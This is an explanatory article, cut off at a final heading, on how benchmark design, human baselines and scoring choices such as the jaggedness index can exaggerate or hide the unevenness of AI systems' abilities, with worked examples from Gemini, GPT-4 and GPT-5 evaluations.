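# Measurement artifacts that exaggerate or hide the unevenness of AI capabilities

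## What uneven capability means and how measurement can distort it

Jaggedness is the unevenness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's abilities across tasks, judged against the human pattern of abilities. A jagged system does well at some things most people find hard and fails at others most people find easy. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school mathematicians. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) reports that a few months later, a software engineer told several leading chatbots that a car had to go to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and the chatbots recommended walking. Such chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from vast bodies of text.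 Developers then train them further to hold conversations, write code or work through problems.

Much of the evidence about such unevenness comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, meant to measure one ability. One example from The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* is GSM-8K, which consists of more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems. The usual score is accuracy, the fraction of items that the system gets right. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same items. A system's capability profile is its scores on several tasks, put on a common scale. A peak in the profile is a task on which the system performs far better, relative to people, than it does on other tasks, and a gap is one on which it performs far worse.

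A measurement artifact is a feature of a result that comes from how the system was measured, not from its ability. Artifacts create some of the reported peaks and gaps in AI capabilities and hide some of the real ones.

### Where the word comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a version of the observation that AI capabilities are uneven in 1988. The word "jagged" entered the discussion in September 2023 with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues. Their frontier separates tasks that people do better with AI from tasks they do worse with it. They called it jagged because two tasks that look equally difficult to a professional can fall on opposite sides.

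On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted a note on social media, *Jagged Intelligence*, that gave the idea its popular form. He presented the phrase as a new coinage. According to O'Toole (2026) in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before. Newspapers still tend to credit Karpathy alone.

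The meaning changed along with the phrase, since Dell'Acqua and colleagues had studied people working with an AI system, while Karpathy was describing the model by itself. The models of mid-2024 could solve complex mathematics problems, yet they misjudged which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger, and one counted only two letters "r" in "barrier". They could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlap. Karpathy qualified both the successes and the failures with "by human standards", and contrasted the models with people, in whom many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving ability improve together from birth to adulthood.

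The word "jaggedness" has since taken on more meanings. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) use it for five things that researchers have studied: uneven results across types of task, larger models doing worse than smaller ones, accuracy that falls when a model reasons for longer, accuracy that collapses beyond some level of complexity, and small differences in a model's specification that lead to large differences in its behaviour. Only the first fits the definition at the head of this section. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) tie that definition to the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. They point out that humans are uneven too, so a model that shared this pattern would count as smooth.

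Karpathy's particular examples are out of date. According to Metz, many of the weaknesses critics named in 2024 and early 2025 were gone by April 2026.

### The consultant experiment of 2023

The experiment behind the 2023 paper is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because its participants used OpenAI's GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023. But the paper remains a standard reference. The journal *Organization Science* published it in March 2026, and Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) still recommends it to executives as a lesson in when to trust AI.

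The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. The researchers gave about half of them a product-development exercise and the other half a business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training material on writing prompts.

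In the product exercise, the consultants had to propose a new shoe for a neglected market, working through 18 subtasks from brainstorming to a press release. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, those with GPT-4 5.7, and those with GPT-4 and training 5.9. AI users also completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked 25.1% faster.

In the business case, consultants used a spreadsheet and a set of interview notes to recommend the brand with the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer it suggested. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and training. Across both AI groups combined, the share was 19 percentage points lower than without AI. The paper's abstract gives this as "19% less likely", but the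 relative drop is about 23%. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones.

The experiment is strong evidence about people because the assignment was random, the groups were large, and the consultants had a stake in doing well. It is much weaker evidence about the shape of GPT-4's abilities. The researchers designed the business case so that consultants would excel and the model would struggle, and they pretested both exercises repeatedly until each fell on the intended side of the frontier. Only one task lay beyond the frontier, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge as an inherent limitation. The two exercises were also scored differently, one with a grade out of ten and the other as right or wrong, and neither score measures GPT-4 working alone. The experiment therefore shows that the frontier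 can separate two realistic tasks in one profession, but no study built this way could show how often that happens or how large the drops in ability are.

### What people read into a profile

The consultants had trouble inferring what the AI could do. When a person is competent at one task, that is decent evidence of competence at a similar one, and readers assume the same of machines. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarizes two experiments on this assumption. In one, participants saw how an agent had done on one task and predicted how it would do on another. Their predictions were good when the agent was human but poor when it was a language model. In the other, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people project human notions of difficulty onto the model, where those notions do not apply.

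A reported peak can therefore lead users to trust a system too much on other tasks. Morris and colleagues warn that users may take a spike in one area as a sign of the system's general level. Gans (2026), an economist, argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that people may also make the opposite mistake, avoiding a tool that would help them with many tasks because they fear rare failures and cannot tell where those will occur.

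Gans illustrates how averages can mislead by imagining a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The pylons are tasks the model has mastered, and the spans are the risky stretches between them. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A traveller who will accept an average of at most 6 metres would cross based on the engineer's figure, but should not. The example is hypothetical and assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. If people mostly bring tasks of the kind the model has mastered, the engineer's average may overstate the risk instead.

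People also use capability profiles to argue about how general AI has become. Morris and colleagues judge a system's progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities, by its weakest abilities. On that view, one weakness measured in error can lower the rating of the whole system. The AI researcher François Chollet told Metz that AI has "a lot of different skills" and no general intelligence. Chollet had just released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles. An average untrained person can solve all of them, while the leading systems of early 2026 had mastered none. How much such a contrast shows depends on how the testers obtained the human and machine results.

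### Four numbers behind every claim

To say that an AI system is jagged across two tasks, A and B, one needs at least four numbers: the system's score on A, the human score on A, the system's score on B and the human score on B. Subtracting the human score from the AI score on each task shows where the system stands relative to people. The unevenness is the difference between those two standings:

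unevenness = (AI on A − humans on A) − (AI on B − humans on B)

Everyday claims seldom supply all four. The example of the miscounted letters in "barrier" gives one AI failure and leaves the reader to assume that people can count to three, which is safe enough. Assuming that people can answer the car question is less safe. Metz calls it a trick question that most people would find laughably simple, but doesn't report how many people get it right.

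If just one of the four numbers is wrong, the result is wrong by the same amount. For example, if the AI score on A is 15 points too high, the measured unevenness is off by 15 points. An error that shifts all four numbers equally cancels out, and so does one that shifts both AI scores equally. A clumsy prompt that lowers the system's score by 10 points on each task makes it look weaker overall but doesn't change its measured unevenness. The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose works the same way, since it is zero for a system that is equally better, or equally worse, than people at everything.

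In this example with invented figures, task A is answering questions about contracts and task B is answering questions about charts. The first row of the table gives the reported scores in per cent, and each later row corrects one more number.

| | AI, contracts | Humans, contracts | AI, charts | Humans, charts | AI minus humans, contracts | AI minus humans, charts | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
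| As reported | 90 | 70 | 60 | 80 | +20 | −20 | 40 |
| Without contract questions the AI had memorized | 75 | 70 | 60 | 80 | +5 | −20 | 25 |
| With charts large enough for the AI to read | 75 | 70 | 75 | 80 | +5 | −5 | 10 |
| With the same group of people on both tasks | 75 | 70 | 75 | 70 | +5 | +5 | 0 |

Without corrections, the report would have described a system that was very good with contracts and very bad with charts. After three corrections, none larger than 15 points, the system is slightly better than people at both. If a lenient grader had added 5 points to every reported score, the system's standings relative to people would still have been +20 and −20.

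Errors can also make a profile look more even than it is. Suppose the reported scores had been accurate, so the 40-point gap was real, and leaked answers had then raised the chart score from 60 to 90. The standings would become +20 and +10, and the remaining 10-point gap would hide most of a real weakness.

With real scores, even an error that affects every test in the same way may change the shape of the profile near the top of the scale, because a system already at 95% cannot gain another 10 points. The example also depends on a point on the contract test being worth the same as a point on the chart test, which needs a separate argument.

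### Three verdicts, and what to check

A reported peak or gap in AI capability can fail close inspection in three ways, and The Yale Review has an example of each.

Spurious unevenness appears in the measurements but not in the AI's abilities. For example, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and far worse on later ones, which suggests that its high scores came largely from memory. Misattributed unevenness is real, but the observer credits or blames the wrong ability. A neural network described in 2018 classified skin lesions accurately in part because photographs of malignant ones often included a ruler. Hidden unevenness is also real, but the measure does not show it. Several models' scores on ordinary school mathematics problems did not show how badly the models would do once Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail,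 such as the size of five of the kiwis to be counted.

The three verdicts have different consequences. Someone who learns that a peak is spurious should trust the system less on that task. Learning that a gap was misattributed gives users no reason to change how much they trust the system, because a model that misreads charts will give wrong answers about them whatever the cause. But the mistake can mislead a developer into spending months improving the model's reasoning when the problem is its visual perception. Hidden unevenness is the most awkward of the three because nothing in the published score prompts anyone to look for it.

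Whoever has to judge a reported peak or gap can work through the choices behind it roughly in the order in which the testers made them:

1. The scale. Scores from different tests need a common unit before anyone can compare them.
2. The people. Experts, students and paid online workers set very different baselines, and swapping one group for another moves only the human numbers.
3. The tasks. A profile covers only the tasks that someone chose to include, and adding or dropping a few can make the same system look more jagged or less.
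4. The test questions. Testers who keep the items that a model fails lower the AI score and leave the ability untouched.
5. Memorized answers, which raise the AI score on whichever tests have leaked into the training data.
6. The form of the input. A model may fail to read a word or an image correctly and lose marks for reasoning.
7. The set-up. Prompts, tools, computing budget and the surrounding software can all hold a system below its full ability, often on one kind of task more than on another.
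8. The counting of attempts. One success in ten tries and ten in ten are different achievements, though a generous scoring rule may treat them alike.
9. The combining of scores, where an average can bury a gap and a test that has become too easy can hide a peak.

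## Turning scores into a capability profile

Subtracting human percentages from AI percentages, as in the example of contracts and charts, assumes that a point means the same on every test, which is seldom true. A ten-point lead is large on a test where almost everyone scores between 60 and 70, but modest on one where people's scores run from 0 to 100. To address this, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in January 2026 to express each lead or deficit in units of how much people's scores vary, and then reduce the whole profile to a single number, the jaggedness index J.

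### How the index works

The method starts with a capability framework, which is a list of the abilities the profile will cover, and a test for each ability. The next step converts the system's score on each test to a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the system's score, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of human scores, a measure of how widely they spread. A z of 0 means that the system matches the human average, and a z of −1 means that it scores one standard deviation below that average.

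Some z-scores come out absurdly large. On a task that no human can do at all, everyone scores zero, so σ is zero and z is infinite. One such task would drown out the rest of the profile, so Morris and colleagues clip every z-score at a limit C:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

Clipping at C = 3 turns a z of 8 into 3 and a z of −5 into −3. The paper acknowledges that this ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggests tying it to something meaningful, such as the 99th percentile of people (a z of about 2.3) or the 99.9th (about 3.1). It also mentions a version based on the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme scores hardly affect, but its worked example uses clipped z-scores.

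The index is the standard deviation of those clipped z-scores:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

N is the number of tests, z′ᵢ is the clipped z-score on test i, and z̄′ is the average of the clipped z-scores. J is 0 when all the z-scores are equal, and it cannot exceed C. With two tests, J is half the distance between the two z-scores.

### The two-task example

Morris and colleagues tried the method on two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor Gemini 3 Pro. For mathematics they used AIME 2025, a 15-problem exam for American high-school students who qualified through an earlier contest. For visual reasoning they used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. The human scores on the puzzles come from paid online workers.

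| Test | Human average | σ | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores average 0.49, and each is 1.50 from that average, so J = 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average is 1.38 and J is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. The newer model did better on both tests, but it improved far more on the one where its predecessor was weak. Morris and colleagues interpret the fall in J as Gemini's capabilities becoming smoother. They say the numbers are only "illustrative of the method" and do not endorse the two benchmarks.

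The example has another problem, which Morris and colleagues do not mention. The formula needs the spread of scores across people, but the 22.8% for ARC-AGI-1 is the spread across puzzles. It comes from *H-ARC*, in which LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave 946 people five random puzzles each from a set of 400. They calculated the share of people who solved each puzzle and then averaged across the puzzles, so their standard deviation measures how much the puzzles differ in difficulty. (Their significance test, which compares these 400 puzzles with 400 easier ones, has 798 degrees of freedom, consistent with counting 800 puzzles rather than people.) The claim by Morris and colleagues that Gemini 2.5 Pro sits at about the bottom 16% of human performance is therefore unsupported.

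The right figure is harder to determine. LeGris and colleagues report that 33.8% of participants solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. Those shares imply a standard deviation across people of at least 33 percentage points, regardless of how the other participants scored. But each person had only five puzzles, so some got easier or harder ones by chance, and scores on the full set would vary less.

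### How J moves when the model stays the same

The first row of the next table comes from Morris and colleagues. The other rows are new calculations from the same model scores, each with a different human baseline or clipping limit.

| Choice | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | J, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| People get two attempts at each ARC puzzle instead of three | 1.41 | 0.83 |
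| People get one attempt at each ARC puzzle | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| σ of 33 points on ARC | 1.35 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary adults as the mathematics baseline, C = 3 | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Ordinary adults as the mathematics baseline, C = 2.3 | 1.66 | 0.91 |

The rows on attempts use two other averages that LeGris and colleagues report for the same people and puzzles, 60.2% after two attempts and 47.8% after one. A lower human average raises the models' scores relative to humans on their weaker test and lowers J.

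The last two rows rest on the safe assumption that most adults would solve few or no AIME problems. Both models would then score far above the ceiling and receive a z of exactly C, so J would depend only on the ARC score and the value chosen for C, not on how good either model is at mathematics.

Gemini 3 Pro comes out smoother than Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row, so the direction of the change holds up well across these choices. The size of the change varies more, with the fall in J ranging from 0.37 to 0.75. A single value of J is hard to interpret without knowing the choices behind it, since Gemini 3 Pro under one baseline (1.26) looks more jagged than Gemini 2.5 Pro under another (1.14).

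A model that got everything right on both tests would have a J of 0.47, because the tests' different human averages and spreads would give it a z of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A model that solved every ARC puzzle but averaged 11.7 out of 15 on AIME would have a z of 1.57 on both and a J of 0. If it then learned to solve the remaining mathematics problems, its J would rise to 0.47, indicating a more jagged profile.

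The same ceiling makes percentiles calculated from z-scores unreliable. Morris and colleagues assume that human scores follow a normal distribution, but with their figures for ARC-AGI-1, this would mean that about 6% of people score above 100%.

### Which abilities go on the list

Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of capability framework and leave the choice to the user.

A framework of cognitive abilities takes its list from psychology, with headings such as reasoning, memory and perception. It usually has ten to twenty headings, few enough to take in at a glance, and suits people who want to compare AI with the human mind. But it may leave out abilities that only machines have, and nobody has established that a model with a good score for, say, working memory will do well at tasks that require it.

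Practical skills such as writing and coding are easier for users to interpret, and many benchmarks already test them. But the US Department of Labor lists 232 work activities and the European Commission lists about 14,000 skills, so a short selection from either list is hard to justify on principle. Both lists may also change as jobs do.

A framework of deployed impacts covers the tasks people use AI for, perhaps taking their economic value into account. This may be what policymakers most want to know, but the profile lags because a task enters it only after people have started using AI for it.

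Whichever kind one picks, J depends on how finely the list divides abilities. Suppose someone adds eight more mathematics tests to the two-task example and Gemini 2.5 Pro has a z of 1.99 on each. J falls from 1.50 to 0.90 because the weakness in visual reasoning, though still the same size, is now one entry in ten instead of one in two.

A published profile shows the effect with real scores. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used a well-established psychological theory of human abilities to draw up ten headings worth ten points each, with full marks meaning the level of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-5 earned these scores:

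| Ability | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 |
| Visual processing | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 6 |
| Speed | 3 |

These are not z-scores, so their standard deviation of 3.13 points is not J, but it measures spread in the same way. Merging the two kinds of long-term memory into one heading with a score of 2 lowers it to 2.88 and removes the zero, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider the most important weakness in the profile. Splitting mathematics instead into the five subjects they test, all with full marks, raises it from 3.13 to 3.28. Dividing a heading can raise or lower the standard deviation, depending on whether the extra entries are far from the middle of the profile or near it.

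By this measure GPT-5 is more uneven than GPT-4, whose ten scores have a standard deviation of 2.69. GPT-5 improved on seven of the ten abilities, while its memory storage score stayed at zero. The scale also hides unevenness above the level of educated adults, since a system that far surpasses them at mathematics gets the same ten points as one that equals them.

Psychology does not settle where the divisions should go. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also list ten cognitive abilities, but a different set of ten. They group vision and hearing under perception and give social cognition its own heading, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues place the understanding of other minds under reasoning. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list but recommend measuring it separately. Readers are best protected when whoever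 chose the list did so before seeing the scores.

### Equal steps in a score

Even when the people and tasks are agreed on, J adds and subtracts scores as though equal gains on a test always reflected equal gains in ability. AIME problems vary widely in difficulty, so rising from 13 correct answers to 14 probably takes more mathematical ability than rising from 3 to 4, yet either step adds 0.29 to z.

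*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online essay, explains that most measures of ability give an order but not equal intervals. The Celsius scale has equal intervals, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. On a mathematics test, someone who scores six out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores four, but it would be silly to call them 50% better. The scores may stretch some differences in the underlying ability and shrink others.

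One of the essay's examples uses time horizons, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. It was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability grew in proportion to minutes, the update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the start of computing to Opus 4.5. On a scale that counts doublings, the same update is an advance of 1.3 doublings.

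Z-scores do not fix this, because dividing by σ changes the size of the unit but leaves any warping in the scale. IQ tests go further and fit people's ranks to a bell curve, but then the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the test-makers defined it that way.

Burnell and colleagues use a different unit, the percentage of people that a system outperforms. Under the bell-curve assumption of Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro is at about the 98th percentile in mathematics and the 15th in visual reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro is at about the 99th and the 68th. From the first model to the second, the index falls by 63% when calculated from percentiles and by 40% when calculated from z-scores.

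A change of unit can also reverse a comparison. Take two invented models:

| | z on test A | z on test B | J from z-scores | J from percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 17 points |
| Model Y | 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 points |

Model Y is more jagged than the other model by z-score but much smoother by percentile, because percentiles shrink the differences between high scorers. Scores that give only an order are enough to rank models on a single test, but not to rank them by unevenness, which requires comparing the sizes of gaps at different points on the scale.

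J is defensible if read literally, as a measure of distance in units of human variation. That is a definite quantity, even if it is not a distance in ability. Humans are only the default yardstick, which the essay illustrates with a bat scientist who finds that humans have astonishing vision and atrocious biosonar. But the literal reading does not support saying that one model's abilities are 40% smoother than another's.

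### Has anyone used it?

Morris and colleagues left measuring particular models to future research. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published J for more than two tasks or for a model newer than Gemini 3 Pro. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with hypothetical systems. They consider existing tests inadequate, with large gaps in coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In a blog post also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build better tests. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both long superseded.

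Other researchers have published jaggedness scores, but these have no human baseline and so are not comparable with J. *Jagged Judges* (2026) examines how steadily AI models hold to their verdicts when they act as judges, and defines jaggedness as the standard deviation of a model's instability across datasets. At the first five levels of pressure, the less stable judges were also more jagged, but at the sixth level the relationship reversed. A ceiling effect alone could produce this reversal, because if a judge gives way almost every time, its instability can vary little across datasets.

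*GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of strategic reasoning in games, uses an index of "local jaggedness" that, unlike J, subtracts the variation expected from random error. Without that correction, random error alone makes a system look uneven. A model with exactly the same standing relative to people on ten tests, each measured with a random error of 0.3 standard deviations, would typically get a J of nearly 0.3 instead of 0.

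## Choosing the people the AI is compared with

The two human averages in the Gemini example came from very different people, contest students for the AIME and paid online workers for the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88% on the AIME, 46 points above the students' 42%, and 41% on the puzzles, 23 points below the workers' 64%, so the unevenness is about 70 points.

If the online workers had taken both tests, they would have solved very few AIME problems. An average of 3% would have put the model 85 points ahead in mathematics and made the unevenness 108. If the students had taken both tests, they would probably have beaten the workers at the puzzles. An average of 90% would have put the model 49 points behind there, for an unevenness of 95. Both averages are guesses, but it is fairly safe to say that mixing the groups hid some of the model's unevenness. In the invented example of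 contracts and charts, mixing two groups exaggerated the unevenness.

### From online workers to the best human alive

Two sensible choices of people can produce very different baselines on the same test. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search is little help. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after a correction for errors the experts spotted in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, although they had unrestricted access to the web and spent more than half an hour on average.

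AI developers more often report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. The original checkers can't serve as its baseline, because the selection guarantees them a score of 100%. A fair baseline requires new experts, and Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, put their score at about 70%. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond, 31 points below the experts. It probably still beat the outsiders, who scored 34% on the full set and would presumably have done worse on Diamond, which excludes the questions most of them answered correctly. The same GPT-4 score could therefore be presented as a gap in graduate-level science by citing the experts, or as a peak by citing the outsiders.

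Some benchmarks use a panel instead, and count a task as solvable by humans if anyone on the panel solves it. The average online worker solved 64% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, yet LeGris and colleagues found that 98.8% of the puzzles had at least one solver. About 12 people tried each puzzle. If each person has a chance p of solving it, the chance that at least one of n people will is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

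If only 30% of people can solve a puzzle, a panel of 12 people chosen at random has a nearly 99% chance of including at least one who can. When a panel gets credit for every puzzle that at least one member solves, its score therefore depends heavily on its size.

The choice between an average person and a panel can also change the shape of a profile. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at 96.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. People average about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, but at least two people have solved each of its puzzles, so the panel score is 100%. The model leads the average person by 32 points on the first test and 25 on the second, so it looks strong on both. It trails the panels by 3 points and 15, which makes ARC-AGI-2 look like a weak spot. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the AI's score itself depends on the human baseline, because it is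 based on how many actions the system takes compared with people.

The most demanding baseline is the best human alive. It is hard to measure because the best person in a sample is rarely the best in the world, and Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. The best human is also a different person on each task, so a system that trails the best mathematician at mathematics and the best lawyer at law may still be better at the two combined than any one person.

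### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in about the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for lawyers that many US states share. This apparent peak in the model's abilities came largely from the group of test-takers it was compared with.

The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The 90th-percentile figure matches a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained the problem in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*: most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat takers tend to score lower. Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 and changed the people. These are the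 resulting percentiles:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July test-takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time test-takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

(Martínez also gives 48 for the whole exam among people who passed, but 45 fits the other figures better.)

With the same answers, GPT-4 ranks in the top tenth of February takers but just below the middle of the people who passed. Its profile is also more uneven when it is compared with people who passed. Its percentile on the multiple-choice questions is 26 points higher than on the essays among February takers, and 54 points higher among people who passed. Using the weaker comparison group hid about half of the gap between multiple-choice and essay performance, and the essays are closer to lawyers' daily work.

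The last two rows are estimates. Martínez had no published score distribution for either group, so he assumed that scores follow a bell curve and inferred the spread for the whole exam from New York's pass rate. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the simulated exam reject the 68th-percentile figure. The essay marks are also uncertain, because the lawyers who graded them had neither the official rubric nor the training. Nine fewer points on the essays would have moved GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th. The 90th percentile still doesn't show how GPT-4 compared with lawyers, because it comes from a comparison with a group made up mostly of people who had failed the exam.

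### The same people under different conditions

Many human baselines lack the documented comparison group that the bar exam had. Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025). According to Romero and colleagues, the review found small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answering different sets of questions, and no statement of uncertainty. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues cite the same review when discussing reports that place a model "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were.

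A separate audit, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one report stated a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks, cut each to two answer options, and gave them to people under four conditions. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and saw the question either before the image or only after it. They were least accurate (67%) when they glimpsed the image before seeing the question, and most accurate (81%) when they saw the question first and had unlimited viewing time. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat people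 in the first case and only 6 did in the second. Many of the models were small or old, so we can learn little about frontier models from these counts, but they show that changing the test conditions for people can move a model from above human level to below it, even when the model's answers stay the same.

The most extreme case is V\*, a benchmark that tests small details in large images. Its published human accuracy is 98.95%, but people in the experiment reached only 60.6% in the easiest condition, where guessing would have given 50%. The comparison is approximate because Kang and colleagues used a sample of the questions and changed the answer format. They suggest that some details may be too small to see on a screen where participants cannot zoom in. V\* and two other benchmarks supplied 30% of all the questions but 76% of those that the stronger models got right and people got wrong.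 Someone who used this baseline unaware of the zoom restriction could easily report a superhuman peak in seeing fine detail.

Time limits can distort a comparison just as badly. The UK Biobank, a large health study, has an intelligence test that gives people two minutes for 13 questions, so their scores reflect speed as well as reasoning. Access to tools varies too. The outsiders who took GPQA could search the web, while people sit the bar exam without books and GPT-4 took it after training on an enormous amount of text. Pay and practice also affect people's effort and skill. A worker on a flat fee has little reason to spend ten minutes on a hard puzzle, while a contest student may have spent years preparing for that kind of problem.

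In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguished performance, which is how well a person or machine does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying ability (summarized in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025). So if testers give people and machines the task in different ways, a difference in performance may not reflect a difference in competence. In the V\* result, for example, the people who scored 61% on a small screen might do far better if they could zoom in.

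The distinction matters even when a benchmark has no human baseline and readers assume that people would get everything right. Ying and colleagues gave 117 online participants questions from nine benchmarks, most of them about social or moral judgement. Participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average, and 73% of the time on questions about identifying irony. A hypothetical model that scored 85% on the irony questions would look 15 points worse than an imagined perfect human but would be 12 points better than the people in the study.

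That lead may not reflect better judgement either. Participants rated their answers on sliders instead of picking from a list, and some official answers are doubtful, so people may have lost marks for competent answers. One benchmark labels the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, while participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

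McCaslin and colleagues propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities that would expose many of these problems. Under the standard, developers should describe who the human participants were, how they recruited them and drew out their best performance, and how the human test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. These details would let readers see when two baselines are incompatible, but would not correct for the differences.

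### One sample for every test

The simplest way to do that is to give every test to the same people. Burnell and colleagues propose a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). They want a wide range of people who have also developed the knowledge and skills that real-world tasks require. Participants would get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the AI.

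Such a sample would prevent the mix-up in the Gemini example, because a difference between a system's percentiles on two tests could no longer come from comparing it with two different groups. But it would show little of a model's progress near the top of the scale, since a model that solved a handful of AIME problems would already outperform almost everyone. Even a sample of 1,000 people would contain only about ten from the top 1%. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and they would want further scrutiny of any system that reached the 99th percentile on everything.

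The education requirement also affects the shape of the profile. It probably raises the human average more for algebra than for recognizing a sarcastic tone, which would make an AI system look relatively weaker at algebra. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with an even more educated group, the "well-educated adult", so this effect should be larger in their profiles. Neither choice is wrong, but the resulting profiles are not interchangeable.

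### A scale for the whole population

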